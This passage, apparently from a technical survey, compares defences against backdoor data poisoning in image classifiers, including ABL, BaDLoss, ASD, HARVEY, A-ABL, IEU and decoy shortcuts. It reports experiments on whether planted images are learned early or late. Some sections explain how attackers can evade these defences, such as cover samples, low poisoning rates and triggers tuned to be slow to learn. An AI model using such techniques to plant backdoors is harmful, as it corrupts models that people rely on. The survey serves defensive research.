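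If every mislabelled frog is labelled "truck" instead, the best prediction becomes 60% "frog" and 40% "truck", with losses of 0.5 on the correct label and 0.9 on the wrong one. The gap is narrower because the wrong labels are all the same, but the correct labels are still the majority. Shen and Sanghavi saw the model fit the mislabelled examples late in this case too.

The label "aeroplane" on a frog image with a trigger conflicts with the labels on the other frog images, but the network can learn to associate the trigger with "aeroplane" without changing what it has learned about frogs. It learns the same association from every planted image, so an update on one lowers the loss on the rest.

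In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the gradients of planted images agree with one another. For each parameter, they divided the squared mean of the per-example gradients by their variance, then averaged this signal-to-noise ratio over all parameters. For example, if four images have gradients of 3, 3, 4 and 2 for one parameter, the ratio is 18, but if the gradients are 3, −3, 4 and −2, it is only 0.03. They used the Blended attack, which overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, and varied both the poisoning rate and the pattern's opacity. The planted images had a much higher ratio than the genuine ones in every case, especially in the early epochs. Their gradients were also larger in magnitude.

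These measurements explain why a trigger can be quick to learn, but the number of planted images still matters. Wu and colleagues found that at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the planted gradients were long and well aligned but too few to dominate the updates. At a 10% rate, a batch of 128 images contains about 13 planted ones. With 250 planted images among 50,000, more than half of the batches contain none, so the network learns only from genuine images in those updates.

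The same experiments counted forgetting events, in which the network predicts a training image's given label after one epoch but not after the next. Planted images had fewer of these events as the poisoning rate and the trigger's opacity rose, but they had fewer than genuine images only when both were high enough. With a weak attack, the network therefore retains the trigger less reliably than it retains ordinary images.

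### What changes the order

The clearest evidence about the effect of the poisoning rate comes from experiments that keep the trigger fixed. In the BadNets runs by Li and colleagues, the network already learned the planted examples early, and a higher poisoning rate only made it learn them sooner. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) blended random noise into CIFAR-10 images and found that the network learned the planted images more slowly than genuine ones at low poisoning rates but more quickly at high rates.

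The order also depends on the strength of the trigger. In most of Wu and colleagues' runs, planted loss fell much faster than genuine loss, and a more visible pattern widened the difference. The exception was BadNets, whose planted loss fell more slowly than genuine loss, although the finished network had a high ASR. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch is too small to survive data augmentation. A random crop can remove a patch from the corner of an image, and a horizontal flip moves it to the opposite corner. Li and colleagues trained their attacked networks without augmentation, which may be why they saw the opposite order for the same attack.

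Small triggers can be learned slowly even without augmentation. Alex and colleagues recorded CIFAR-10 losses in a run with seven backdoors and no augmentation. Images with a single altered pixel had a higher loss than genuine images throughout, and images with a four-pixel patch had losses close to those of genuine images. These two attacks each used 1% of the training set.

Whether an attack changes the labels doesn't determine whether planted examples are learned before genuine ones. Li and colleagues saw the model fit planted examples early in nine attacks, two of which, SIG and CL, keep the correct labels. In *Narcissus*, which also keeps the correct labels, the attacker optimises a trigger so that the attack needs very few planted images. When Alex and colleagues planted 25 such images, the average loss on them was higher than on genuine images until epoch 10 and lower afterwards.

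The Narcissus result also shows that the answer can depend on when a defender measures the losses. A defence that ranked the images by loss would find the planted ones near the top at epoch 5 and near the bottom at epoch 20. ABL and ITLM also differ in when they measure the losses during training.

Architecture seems to matter less. Li and colleagues used the narrowest WideResNet, while Shen and Sanghavi used one ten times as wide, at least in their label-error tests. Nobody in this debate has isolated the effect of width. But Wu and colleagues saw both orders in one 18-layer network, and Alex and colleagues saw both in one 50-layer network, so the order can reverse without a change of architecture.

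### Using the whole loss trajectory

Alex and colleagues concluded that a defence should look for unusual learning in either direction. Their method, BaDLoss, needs 250 images that the defender knows to be genuine. It mixes them into the training set, trains for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records every image's loss after each epoch. The resulting list of losses, s, is the image's trajectory. Each image then gets the score

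score(i) = average of ln(‖sᵢ − s_g‖ + 10⁻⁸) over the 50 nearest genuine trajectories s_g

BaDLoss removes the 40% of training images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Here is how distance treats four invented trajectories, with a single genuine one for comparison:

| Image | Loss after epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Distance from the genuine trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Known genuine | 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 | 0 |
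| Harder genuine | 2.2, 1.5, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Planted, learned early | 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Planted, learned late | 2.6, 2.4, 1.9 | 1.9 |

A rule that flags low loss would catch only the third image, and a rule that flags high loss would catch only the fourth. BaDLoss can flag both images because their loss trajectories are far from the genuine one.

The main test planted several backdoors in the same dataset, as might happen when unrelated attackers post poisoned images on the web. CIFAR-10 had seven, GTSRB had six, and ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images, had five each. The network learned the backdoors together, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the three smaller datasets. The table gives the average ASR, followed by clean accuracy.

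| Dataset | No defence | ABL's selection rule | Spectral signatures | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1 / 91.8 | 63.9 / 90.7 | 46.4 / 90.8 | 8.0 / 88.4 |
| GTSRB | 89.2 / 97.1 | 86.2 / 97.1 | 80.8 / 96.6 | 10.3 / 94.8 |
| Imagenette | 72.8 / 90.9 | 32.8 / 88.1 | 30.6 / 89.2 | 19.2 / 85.6 |
| ImageNet | 88.6 / 58.0 | not tested | not tested | 15.6 / 54.5 |

Alex and colleagues found ABL's unlearning phase unstable, so for the ABL column they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. The column is therefore a fairly direct test of the early-fitting assumption, and the individual results match the loss trajectories. On CIFAR-10, the images from Narcissus and from a frequency-based attack started with a high loss and ended with a lower loss than the genuine images. The low-loss rule cut the ASR of these two attacks from almost 100% to 5% and 15%. The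 other five attacks still had an ASR of 63% or more.

Part of BaDLoss's advantage comes from removing so many images. On CIFAR-10, about 8% of the images were planted, so removing 40% of the dataset discards at least 16,000 genuine images. When Alex and colleagues removed only 20%, the average ASR was 60%, worse than the result for spectral signatures, which removed 15%. The advantage is more convincing on GTSRB, where removing 20% brought the average ASR down to 36%. They chose the 40% figure using the same attacks on CIFAR-10, then applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

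Some backdoors also survived. A wave-pattern attack with correct labels still had an ASR of 34% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on Imagenette. With only one backdoor at a time, BaDLoss lowered the average ASR to 4% on CIFAR-10 but only to 33% on GTSRB, where Neural Cleanse lowered it to 10%.

BaDLoss still relies on the model learning planted images at an unusual speed. If the model learns a trigger slowly at low poisoning rates and quickly at high ones, it may learn it at an ordinary speed at some rate in between. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

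### Few planted images, and triggers with correct labels

Several later defences share ABL's assumption that networks fit planted examples first. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, using three attacks on CIFAR-10. Pattern puts a 6×6-pixel patch in the corner of the image and changes the label. Freq adds a high-frequency disturbance and keeps the correct label. AdapBlend changes labels and also adds cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels.

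They trained each network for ten epochs and used ABL to isolate the 5% of images with the lowest loss. The last two columns give the percentage of all planted images that were in that 5%.

| Attack | ASR without a defence, 5% / 0.3% planted | Found by ABL, 5% planted | Found by ABL, 0.3% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 100 / 99 | 95 | 2 |
| Freq | 99 / 70 | 93 | 1 |
| AdapBlend | 82 / 51 | 0 | 0 |

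At 0.3% there are 150 planted images, and ABL found about three of them for Pattern. A random 5% of the dataset would have included seven or eight.

The two kinds of failure have different causes. Guo and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen planted image had a lower loss than a randomly chosen genuine one. For Pattern and Freq, this happened more than half the time even at 0.3%, though less often than at 5%. These failures occurred because too many easy genuine images had even lower losses than the planted ones. For AdapBlend, the planted image had the lower loss less than half the time at both rates, so the order had reversed.

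Cover samples cause the reversal by making the trigger a less reliable sign of the target label. Suppose an attacker plants equal numbers of triggered images with the target label and with their true labels. A network that relies on the trigger alone can give the target label a probability of only 50%, which leaves a loss of about 0.7 on the planted images. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn which triggered images belong to which group, and this takes longer. AdapBlend also uses different versions of the trigger in training and at test time, so its results don't measure the effect of cover samples alone.

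This protection weakens the attack. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to Freq, its ASR fell from 99% to 2% with 5% planted. The network could already classify the planted images from their ordinary content, and with the cover samples added, relying on the trigger no longer helped.

The result for Pattern at 0.3% is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' argument that an effective trigger has to be easy to learn, because Pattern reached an ASR of 99% with 150 images that ABL could not find. For a backdoor to succeed, the network must learn the trigger by the end of training, which can be long after the defence has ranked the losses.

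Guo and colleagues propose a method of their own, prototype-guided robust learning (PGRL), which doesn't rank images by loss. The defender supplies ten known genuine images per class, and the network trains on these alone for the first five epochs. PGRL then combines two checks:

- It averages the features of each class's genuine images to form a prototype, and assigns every training image to a class according to its similarity to the prototypes. It trains only on images whose given label agrees with this assignment. A balancing step stops it from assigning everything to one class.
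- It gives each image a weight between −1 and 1, according to how close its features are to those of the known genuine images with the same label. A negative weight means gradient ascent, which stops once the network no longer predicts the given label.

The first check works when cover samples delay learning of the trigger, because the network learns the genuine classes first and its predictions then differ from the planted labels. Used alone, it found at least 95% of AdapBlend's planted images but at most 5% of those from Pattern and Freq. The second check alone found at least 91% in every test except AdapBlend at 0.3%, where it found 7%. Together they found between 86% and 100%, with an attack success rate below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six tests. PGRL therefore works on these attacks whether planted images are learned before or after genuine ones, but it needs trusted images,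 which ITLM and ABL do not.

### When a rule meets the opposite order

If a network fits planted images early, ITLM keeps them and discards difficult genuine images. For example, if CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 planted images and α is 0.85, five percentage points below the true share of genuine images, ITLM drops the 7,500 images with the highest loss. If all of these are genuine, planted images rise from 10% of the full set to 11.8% of the remaining set. Restarting the network doesn't help, because the new one trains on a slightly higher share of images with the same trigger and learns it early again.

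If a network learns planted images late, ABL isolates easy genuine images instead and then trains the network to get them wrong. The planted images all stay in the kept set, where no training counteracts the trigger. Wu and colleagues observed this with an attack that leaves labels correct. All 500 images that ABL isolated were genuine when 5% of CIFAR-10 was planted, but all 500 were planted when the share was 10%.

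That sudden change may have another cause besides the larger number of planted examples. An attack with correct labels uses only images from the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. If the 10% refers to the whole training set, every image in the target class carried the trigger, and the network could recognise the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half of the images in the class had no trigger, so the network still had to recognise them by their ordinary features.

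If a dataset contains one backdoor that is learned before the genuine examples and another that is learned after them, trimming only the lowest losses or only the highest cannot remove both. Trimming both ends would require the losses from the right epoch, and would also discard easy and difficult genuine images.

### Where each order has appeared

These are the conditions under which the experiments found each order. All of them used CIFAR-10.

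| Order | Planted examples and training conditions | Observed by |
|---|---|---|
| Planted first | Nine kinds of backdoor, 10% planted, no augmentation | Li and colleagues |
| Planted first | Blended and SIG in most runs, more clearly with more planted images or a stronger trigger | Wu and colleagues |
| Planted first | Pattern and Freq, clearly at 5% and weakly at 0.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| Genuine first | Random or systematic errors in 40% of labels | Shen and Sanghavi |
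| Genuine first | Small visible mark, 250 images | Shen and Sanghavi |
| Genuine first | BadNets patch, with augmentation | Wu and colleagues |
| Genuine first | Single altered pixel, 1% planted, alongside six other backdoors | Alex and colleagues |
| Genuine first | AdapBlend with cover samples, at 5% and 0.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| Order changes during training | Narcissus, 25 images | Alex and colleagues |

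A defender can choose the augmentation and the epoch at which to read the losses, but doesn't know the trigger, the number of planted images or whether there are cover samples. Even a good estimate of the poisoning rate wouldn't be enough to predict whether the planted images will be learned before or after the genuine ones. At a rate of 1%, ABL worked against all six attacks that Li and colleagues tried, while the single-pixel images in the experiment by Alex and colleagues lagged behind the genuine ones throughout.

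## How have later methods changed ABL?

ABL's isolation step may pick out genuine images, and its gradient ascent step may damage the network. Some later methods split the data more accurately. Others work with a rough split, or steer the backdoor into a separate part of the model that the defender throws away.

ABL's results vary widely between tests, so each comparison below uses figures for ABL and the newer method from the same test.

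### Splitting by how far the loss falls

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* introduced a method called ASD in 2023. The defender supplies ten known genuine images per class. These form a clean pool, and all other images go into a polluted pool. The network trains on the clean pool with labels and on the polluted pool without them, so it can learn from triggered images without learning the attacker's label. ASD chooses the clean pool afresh as training goes on:

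1. For 60 epochs, the pool grows by ten images per class every five epochs. ASD picks the images with the lowest loss in each class.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the pool is the half of the training set with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, the pool is the half whose loss falls least in a short trial run.

During the first 90 epochs, a low loss marks an image as genuine, whereas ABL treats it as a sign of poisoning. The network has seen few of the attacker's labels, so it predicts them badly. But it also predicts the labels of difficult genuine images badly, so ranking by loss can't separate those images from poisoned ones.

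ASD uses a trial run to distinguish difficult clean images from poisoned ones. It copies the network, trains part of the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with its given labels, and compares each image's loss before and after. For example, a difficult clean image and a poisoned one might both start with a loss of 4.0. If the clean image's loss falls to 3.5 and the poisoned image's falls to 0.1, the larger drop identifies the poisoned image. ASD then deletes the copy, so the main network never learns from the poisoned labels. Without the trial run, clean accuracy stayed at about 80%.

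The main tests used six attacks. Five of them poisoned 5% of the data and one poisoned a quarter of the target class. These are the averages:

| Dataset | ASR with ABL | ASR with ASD | Clean accuracy with ABL | Clean accuracy with ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| GTSRB | 0.6 | 0.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| VGGFace2 (30 people's faces) | 50.3 | 0.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

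The table makes ABL look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers tried six values of its loss threshold γ and reported the best one for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do this. With γ = 0.5, the value that Li and colleagues used, ABL left an ASR above 99% for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training (γ = 0) was the best choice for four of them. On GTSRB, γ = 0.5 worked against five of the six. ASD used the same settings against all the attacks on a given dataset.

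ASD took about three times as long as ABL on CIFAR-10, and it depends on its trusted images. With one trusted image per class instead of ten, the ASR rose above 99% for Blend and for WaNet, which slightly warps the image. ASD still worked with up to three planted images among the 100 trusted ones, but with four, two of the four attacks tested succeeded almost every time. The trusted images need not come from the same dataset. In a variant that started from 100 ImageNet images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 4%.

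ASD keeps the assumption that a network learns planted images quickly, but applies it only after the network has learned most of the genuine ones. The network then has to learn the planted images faster than the difficult genuine images that remain. This difference in speed can narrow. With 1% of the data planted, more planted images entered the clean pool when a trial run updated every layer of the copy.

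### Training a model to recognise the backdoor

HARVEY does without trusted images. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from the idea that a backdoor is much easier to learn than a whole set of genuine classes. A model that knows the backdoor and little else should therefore be good at recognising planted images. HARVEY builds such a reference model and uses it to clean the data:

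1. Train an ordinary network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Mark the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Start a new reference model and train it on the suspects for ten epochs, using ABL's isolation loss with a much lower threshold. Then run one epoch of gradient ascent on the other images, so that the model forgets them.
3. Split the whole dataset again with the reference model. Continue its training on the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat. The split settles after about ten rounds.
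4. Return wrongly suspected images to the clean set. The last reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also flags most genuine images of the target class. The model from the first round still knows something about genuine images and can pick these out.
5. Train the final network on the clean set in the ordinary way.

ABL uses gradient ascent to remove the backdoor, whereas HARVEY uses it to remove everything except the backdoor. When HARVEY was run without gradient ascent, the final network's clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 81% and 88%.

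HARVEY splits the data using a loss called reverse cross-entropy, which equals C · (1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the image's label and C is a constant. The threshold is C/2, so an image is a suspect if the reference model gives its label a probability above 50%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that ordinary cross-entropy did worse, lowering clean accuracy by 3.5 to 9.5 percentage points, but they set its threshold at 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7% and marks many more images as suspects. Both losses depend only on p_y and rank the images in the same order, so the threshold probably explains the difference.

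The tests used six attacks, five of which poisoned 10% of the data. Each cell gives the average ASR, followed by clean accuracy:

| Dataset and network | ABL | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 11.9 / 88.6 | 0.8 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small WideResNet | 5.5 / 82.8 | 1.2 / 88.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 34-layer ResNet | 17.0 / 47.2 | 0.1 / 57.1 |

ABL's higher averages with the two ResNets each come mostly from one failure, against WaNet on CIFAR-10 (56%) and against Blend on Tiny-ImageNet (almost 100%). Its loss of clean accuracy was more widespread. HARVEY's clean accuracy was close to that of an undefended network, even though it discards many genuine images. To remove all 5,000 BadNets images from CIFAR-10, it discarded about 9,000 images in total.

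HARVEY relies heavily on networks learning planted images before genuine ones. If most planted images start in the high-loss half, the reference model trains mainly on easy genuine images. Any gradient ascent on the planted images makes the model less responsive to the trigger, and later rounds would refine the wrong split.

### Making do with a rough split

A-ABL takes the opposite approach by letting many planted images through. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) noticed in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* that backdoors differ in how they respond to adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. A visible patch influences the network so strongly that tiny changes elsewhere in the image rarely alter the prediction. Faint patterns spread over the whole image are easier to disrupt.

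A-ABL deals with the two kinds of trigger separately. It first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs. It then perturbs every training image by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel and discards the images whose predictions resist the change. Finally, it trains a new network on the remaining images, perturbing each one by up to 8 levels. This last step, called adversarial training, teaches the network to ignore patterns that small changes can destroy, including faint triggers.

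The defence needs both the filter and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training without the filter left BadNets with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The filter followed by ordinary training left Blend at 99.95%, because the filter had removed hardly any of Blend's planted images. It removed nearly all the planted images of IAB, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, but the remaining 0.3%, about 130 images, still gave an ASR of 99.9%. With both steps, the ASR was 2.6% for Blend and 6.9% for IAB.

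A-ABL assumes that every trigger is either strong enough for the filter to catch or weak enough for adversarial training to suppress. It doesn't need planted images to have a low loss early in training. Zhao and Wressnegger found a clear loss gap between planted and genuine images with 10% BadNets images. With 1%, the gap disappeared, but the difference in resistance to perturbation remained.

A-ABL trades clean accuracy for resistance to adversarial perturbation. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for ABL. The network it trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still classified about 47% of test images correctly under adversarial perturbation.

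Interleaved ensemble unlearning (IEU) is closer to ABL. Li, who did not help design ABL, developed it for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another (*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, 2024). Developers usually take a transformer already trained on a large collection of images and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset, which may be poisoned.

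IEU first fine-tunes a very shallow transformer on the poisoned data. This small model can learn a trigger but not much about ordinary images, so it should be confident mainly about poisoned ones. It then screens images while the main transformer trains. If it gives any class a probability above 95%, the image goes into a queue; otherwise, the main transformer trains on the image as usual. Whenever the queue holds a full batch, the main transformer takes a gradient ascent step on that batch.

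This addresses two of ABL's problems. The number of suspects grows with the number of planted images, instead of staying at 1% of the training set. The size of each ascent step also depends on the loss of the previous suspect batch. It ranges from nearly six times the ordinary learning rate, when the main transformer fits the suspects well, to a fifth of that rate when their loss is high. The ascent therefore slows after it has succeeded, but never stops completely.

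IEU can work even when the gate misclassifies some images. For one BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the gate missed 5% of the planted images and flagged 5.6% of the genuine ones, but the final attack success rate (ASR) was 1.0% and clean accuracy was 98.2%. However, IEU needs a larger sample of planted images than ABL does. When Li put only a tenth or a fifth of the planted images in the queue, ISSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger specific to each image, still had an ASR of 100%. With half of them in the queue, the ASR fell to zero.

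The next table shows A-ABL's averages over seven attacks and IEU's over eleven. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy.

| Newer method | Dataset | ABL | Newer method's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ABL | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 / 88.5 | 3.0 / 82.9 |
| A-ABL | GTSRB | 44.1 / 92.8 | 1.3 / 88.0 |
| A-ABL | Tiny-ImageNet | 14.5 / 46.4 | 1.8 / 41.7 |
| IEU | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 / 91.5 | 0.2 / 97.2 |
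| IEU | GTSRB | 35.5 / 90.0 | 12.0 / 84.9 |
| IEU | Tiny-ImageNet | 34.9 / 59.9 | 1.0 / 64.3 |

Li tested ABL on transformers with an isolated set of only poisoned images, so its failures came from the unlearning phase. Li tuned the learning rate for that phase on a single BadNets attack. The same rate left some other backdoors intact and, against WaNet, reduced clean accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

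IEU did worse on GTSRB because traffic signs are so easy to recognise that the gate assigned high confidence to many genuine ones. The ISSBA attack still had an ASR of 100% there, compared with 3.6% under ABL. The WaNet attack also had an ASR of 26% under IEU on CIFAR-10. Both results show that IEU, like ABL, relies on the trigger being clearly easier to learn than the genuine images.

Coreset selection looks for good training data instead of planted images. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that trains a network almost as well as the whole. The method in Zhao and Wressnegger, in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, chooses examples that keep the network uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K:

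entropy = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

With ten classes, entropy is close to zero for a confident prediction and about 2.3 when all classes are equally likely. In every epoch after a warm-up, the method trains on the whole dataset, partly unlearns the examples with the highest entropy totals so far, and adds each example's new entropy to its total. The examples with the highest totals become the coreset, which can be a fixed share of the data, such as 40%, or everything above an adaptive cut-off.

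Adding up each image's entropy over many epochs makes the selection less sensitive to when entropy is measured than ABL's single ranking is to its timing. A network that learns the trigger early becomes and stays confident about planted images, so their total entropy remains low. The method also discards the easiest genuine images, but the network probably learns least from these. It still works only if the network is uncertain about planted images for less time than about the genuine images it keeps.

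The conference presentation grades defences in broad bands against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It counts a defence as failing if clean accuracy falls by at least five percentage points or the ASR is at least 50%. ABL lost too much accuracy against six attacks and failed to stop two of them. Coreset selection had no failures. HARVEY had one, against Adaptive-Blend. This attack uses cover samples and had also defeated ABL's isolation step in tests by Guo and colleagues. HARVEY's failure is to be expected, since its first split also relies on low losses.

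### Trapping the backdoor in a part of the model

A different approach lets one part of a model learn the backdoor and then discards that part. *Trap and Replace* (2022), by Wang, Hong and colleagues, steers the backdoor into a network's classification head, then replaces the head with one trained on genuine images. Causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (2023), uses a separate network to learn the backdoor. In their causal account, the trigger creates an association between image and label that is unrelated to what the image shows. CBD deliberately trains one network to learn this association. It then trains a second network with a penalty for sharing information with the first one's features, and gives less weight to examples that the first network already fits well. The defender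 keeps only the second network.

CBD doesn't need to identify the planted images, but it still assumes that the first network learns the backdoor before much else. Its results compared with ABL's are mixed. In the HARVEY tests by Zhao and Wressnegger, CBD's average ASR was 18.5% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, compared with 11.9% for ABL, and 3.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 17.0%. Its clean accuracy was one to four points higher than ABL's in both. In their A-ABL tests on GTSRB, CBD reduced the ASR to 35.1%, compared with 44.1% for ABL, but its clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 92.8%.

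*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a trap inside a single network. It adds a small side branch, parallel to the main branch, that leads directly from the input image to the final classifier. For an 18-layer ResNet, the side branch has only three blocks. Early in training, the side branch learned the trigger better than the main branch but learned genuine images less well.

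That head start doesn't last, and with no further measures the main branch also learned the backdoors, ending with an average ASR of 91% over five attacks. After the first epoch, the method therefore adds penalties that push the two branches to produce different features and predictions for the same image. The penalties also keep the side branch's features close to its features from the previous epoch, and keep the main branch's features away from them. With all the penalties, the average ASR fell to 0.5%.

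The side branch also learns some easy genuine images, and the main branch would miss these if the side branch kept handling them. To prevent this, the network combines the two predictions with weights that depend on their entropy. The main branch's weight is

w = E_main / (E_main + E_side)

where E_main and E_side are the entropies of the two predictions. If the side branch is sure about an image (0.1) and the main branch isn't (1.5), the main branch has a weight of 0.94 and most of the learning falls to it. For planted images, the penalties stop the main branch from simply copying the side branch's answer. Equal weights also removed a BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy was 82.2% instead of 89.9%.

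After training, the defender deletes the side branch. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the main branch then had an ASR near zero, while the side branch still followed the trigger. The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 75.2 |
| ABL | 39.3 | 62.5 |
| CBD | 33.3 | 64.0 |
| ASD | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| Decoy shortcut | 0.01 | 74.4 |

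The decoy shortcut also reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.4% with the decoy, compared with 91.2% for an undefended network and 70.4% for ABL. Training took about 27% longer than normal.

Like ABL, the decoy shortcut works only if the trigger is simpler than the images' genuine content. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the side branch might not capture triggers with more complex meaning, which an attacker optimises during training.

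### Attackers who try to slow the learning of planted images

Li and colleagues had left open whether an attacker could defeat ABL by making planted images slow to learn. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* tests an attacker who knows how ASD works and tries to make the loss of planted images fall no faster than that of genuine ones. At the highest of four trigger strengths, the ASR was 99.8% without a defence. With ABL, the ASR was 0.8% at the lowest strength but above 99% at the other three. With ASD, it was between 0.9% and 1.3% at all four strengths, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. A different attack, which made planted images resemble the target class in the network's features, reached an ASR of 1.5% against ASD.

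Zhu and colleagues adapted a similar test from the CBD paper for the decoy shortcut. The attacker tried to slow the learning of planted images in general, and the ASR was 99.99% without a defence and 0% with the decoy shortcut. In another test, the attacker specifically tried to keep the side branch from learning the trigger. This worked on the attacker's own copy of the network, where the ASR was 56% for the side branch and almost 100% for the main branch. In the defender's network, the side branch still learned the planted images first, and the final ASR was 0.01%.

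In these tests, the attacker tuned the trigger on one network and the defender trained another from different random parameters. Both papers conclude that the tuning didn't carry over. The tests are therefore good evidence that such triggers are hard to prepare in advance, but much weaker evidence of how ASD or the decoy shortcut would handle images that really were slow to learn. Cover samples can slow learning without tuning on a particular network, and neither paper's main tests include Adaptive-Blend.

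HARVEY's main results cover attackers who ignore the defence, and its test against an adaptive attacker is in a supplement. The A-ABL paper has no adaptive test, and neither do Li's main experiments with IEU. However, IEU's weak result against WaNet suggests that it would be less effective against triggers that are harder to learn.

### What other groups have reproduced

HARVEY, A-ABL and coreset selection come from the same two researchers in Karlsruhe. The HARVEY and A-ABL papers contain identical figures for ABL and CBD on the attacks covered in both, so the two papers count as one re-test of those older methods. None of the other groups discussed here re-tested IEU, the decoy shortcut or the three Karlsruhe methods.

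The Karlsruhe researchers re-tested CBD, as did Zhu and colleagues, and both groups found that it stops some attacks almost completely but misses others. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, for example, the attack success rate with CBD was 1.5% for BadNets and 69% for IAB. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.6% for BadNets and 99% for SIG.

Zhu and colleagues re-tested ASD and confirmed part of the original result. On CIFAR-10, ASD had an ASR of 1.5% against BadNets and 2.0% against Blend, close to the original 1.2% and 1.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about six and four percentage points, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 in the original tests. The re-test used a smaller network and twice the poisoning rate.

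On CIFAR-100, ASD stopped BadNets but left Blend with an ASR of 93%. The small number of trusted images may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues say they gave ASD 0.2% of the training data, which on CIFAR-100 would be 100 images, or one per class. ASD had already failed against Blend on CIFAR-10 with that few.

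## How do the defences fare in independent tests and against informed attackers?

The largest independent test of ABL is BackdoorBench, a project that runs many attacks and defences with the same code. In its 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues paired eight attacks with nine defences on four datasets, five networks and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%. In the 2024 edition, they tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, bringing the total to 11,492 evaluations. Neither edition includes ITLM or SEVER. The defence most similar to SEVER in BackdoorBench is spectral signatures, which applies the same score to features.

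### ABL on CIFAR-10

BackdoorBench adds a measure that Li and colleagues did not report: robust accuracy, the share of triggered test images that receive their true label.

Wu, Chen and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 results for each attack in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. The table shows ABL's results on an 18-layer ResNet. Each cell gives the ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, in that order.

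| Attack | 10% planted | 5% planted |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white patch) | 0.0 / 83.3 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 84.1 / 90.5 |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 0.7 / 77.3 / 64.5 | 0.0 / 65.8 / 48.5 |
| LC (patch and noise, labels correct) | 0.0 / 71.8 / 58.5 | 99.4 / 75.9 / 0.4 |
| SIG (wave pattern, labels correct) | 0.0 / 57.8 / 60.0 | 0.0 / 46.1 / 42.3 |
| LF (smooth, low-frequency pattern) | 0.2 / 81.7 / 84.8 | 98.0 / 66.5 / 1.3 |
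| SSBA (invisible, differs between images) | 0.0 / 80.8 / 84.7 | 0.1 / 81.6 / 79.8 |
| Input-aware (visible, differs between images) | 90.2 / 63.2 / 5.8 | 92.6 / 58.1 / 4.8 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.0 / 83.2 / 85.9 | 95.2 / 69.5 / 3.8 |
| Average with ABL | 11.4 / 74.9 / 66.6 | 48.2 / 68.5 / 33.9 |
| Average without a defence | 97.3 / 90.2 / 2.6 | 94.2 / 92.9 / 5.4 |

When 10% of the training images were planted, ABL stopped every attack except Input-aware, in which the attacker normally controls the training as well as the data. When 5% were planted, ABL also failed against LC, LF and WaNet. An attacker can therefore do better against ABL by planting fewer images.

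Clean accuracy fell by an average of 15 points at the higher rate and 24 at the lower. The LC result at 5% shows that the unlearning phase can reduce clean accuracy by itself. All 500 images that ABL isolated in that case were unpoisoned, so it was in effect unlearning part of a clean dataset. Clean accuracy dropped from 93.3% to 75.9%, and the backdoor survived. Li and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.7 points when they ran ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

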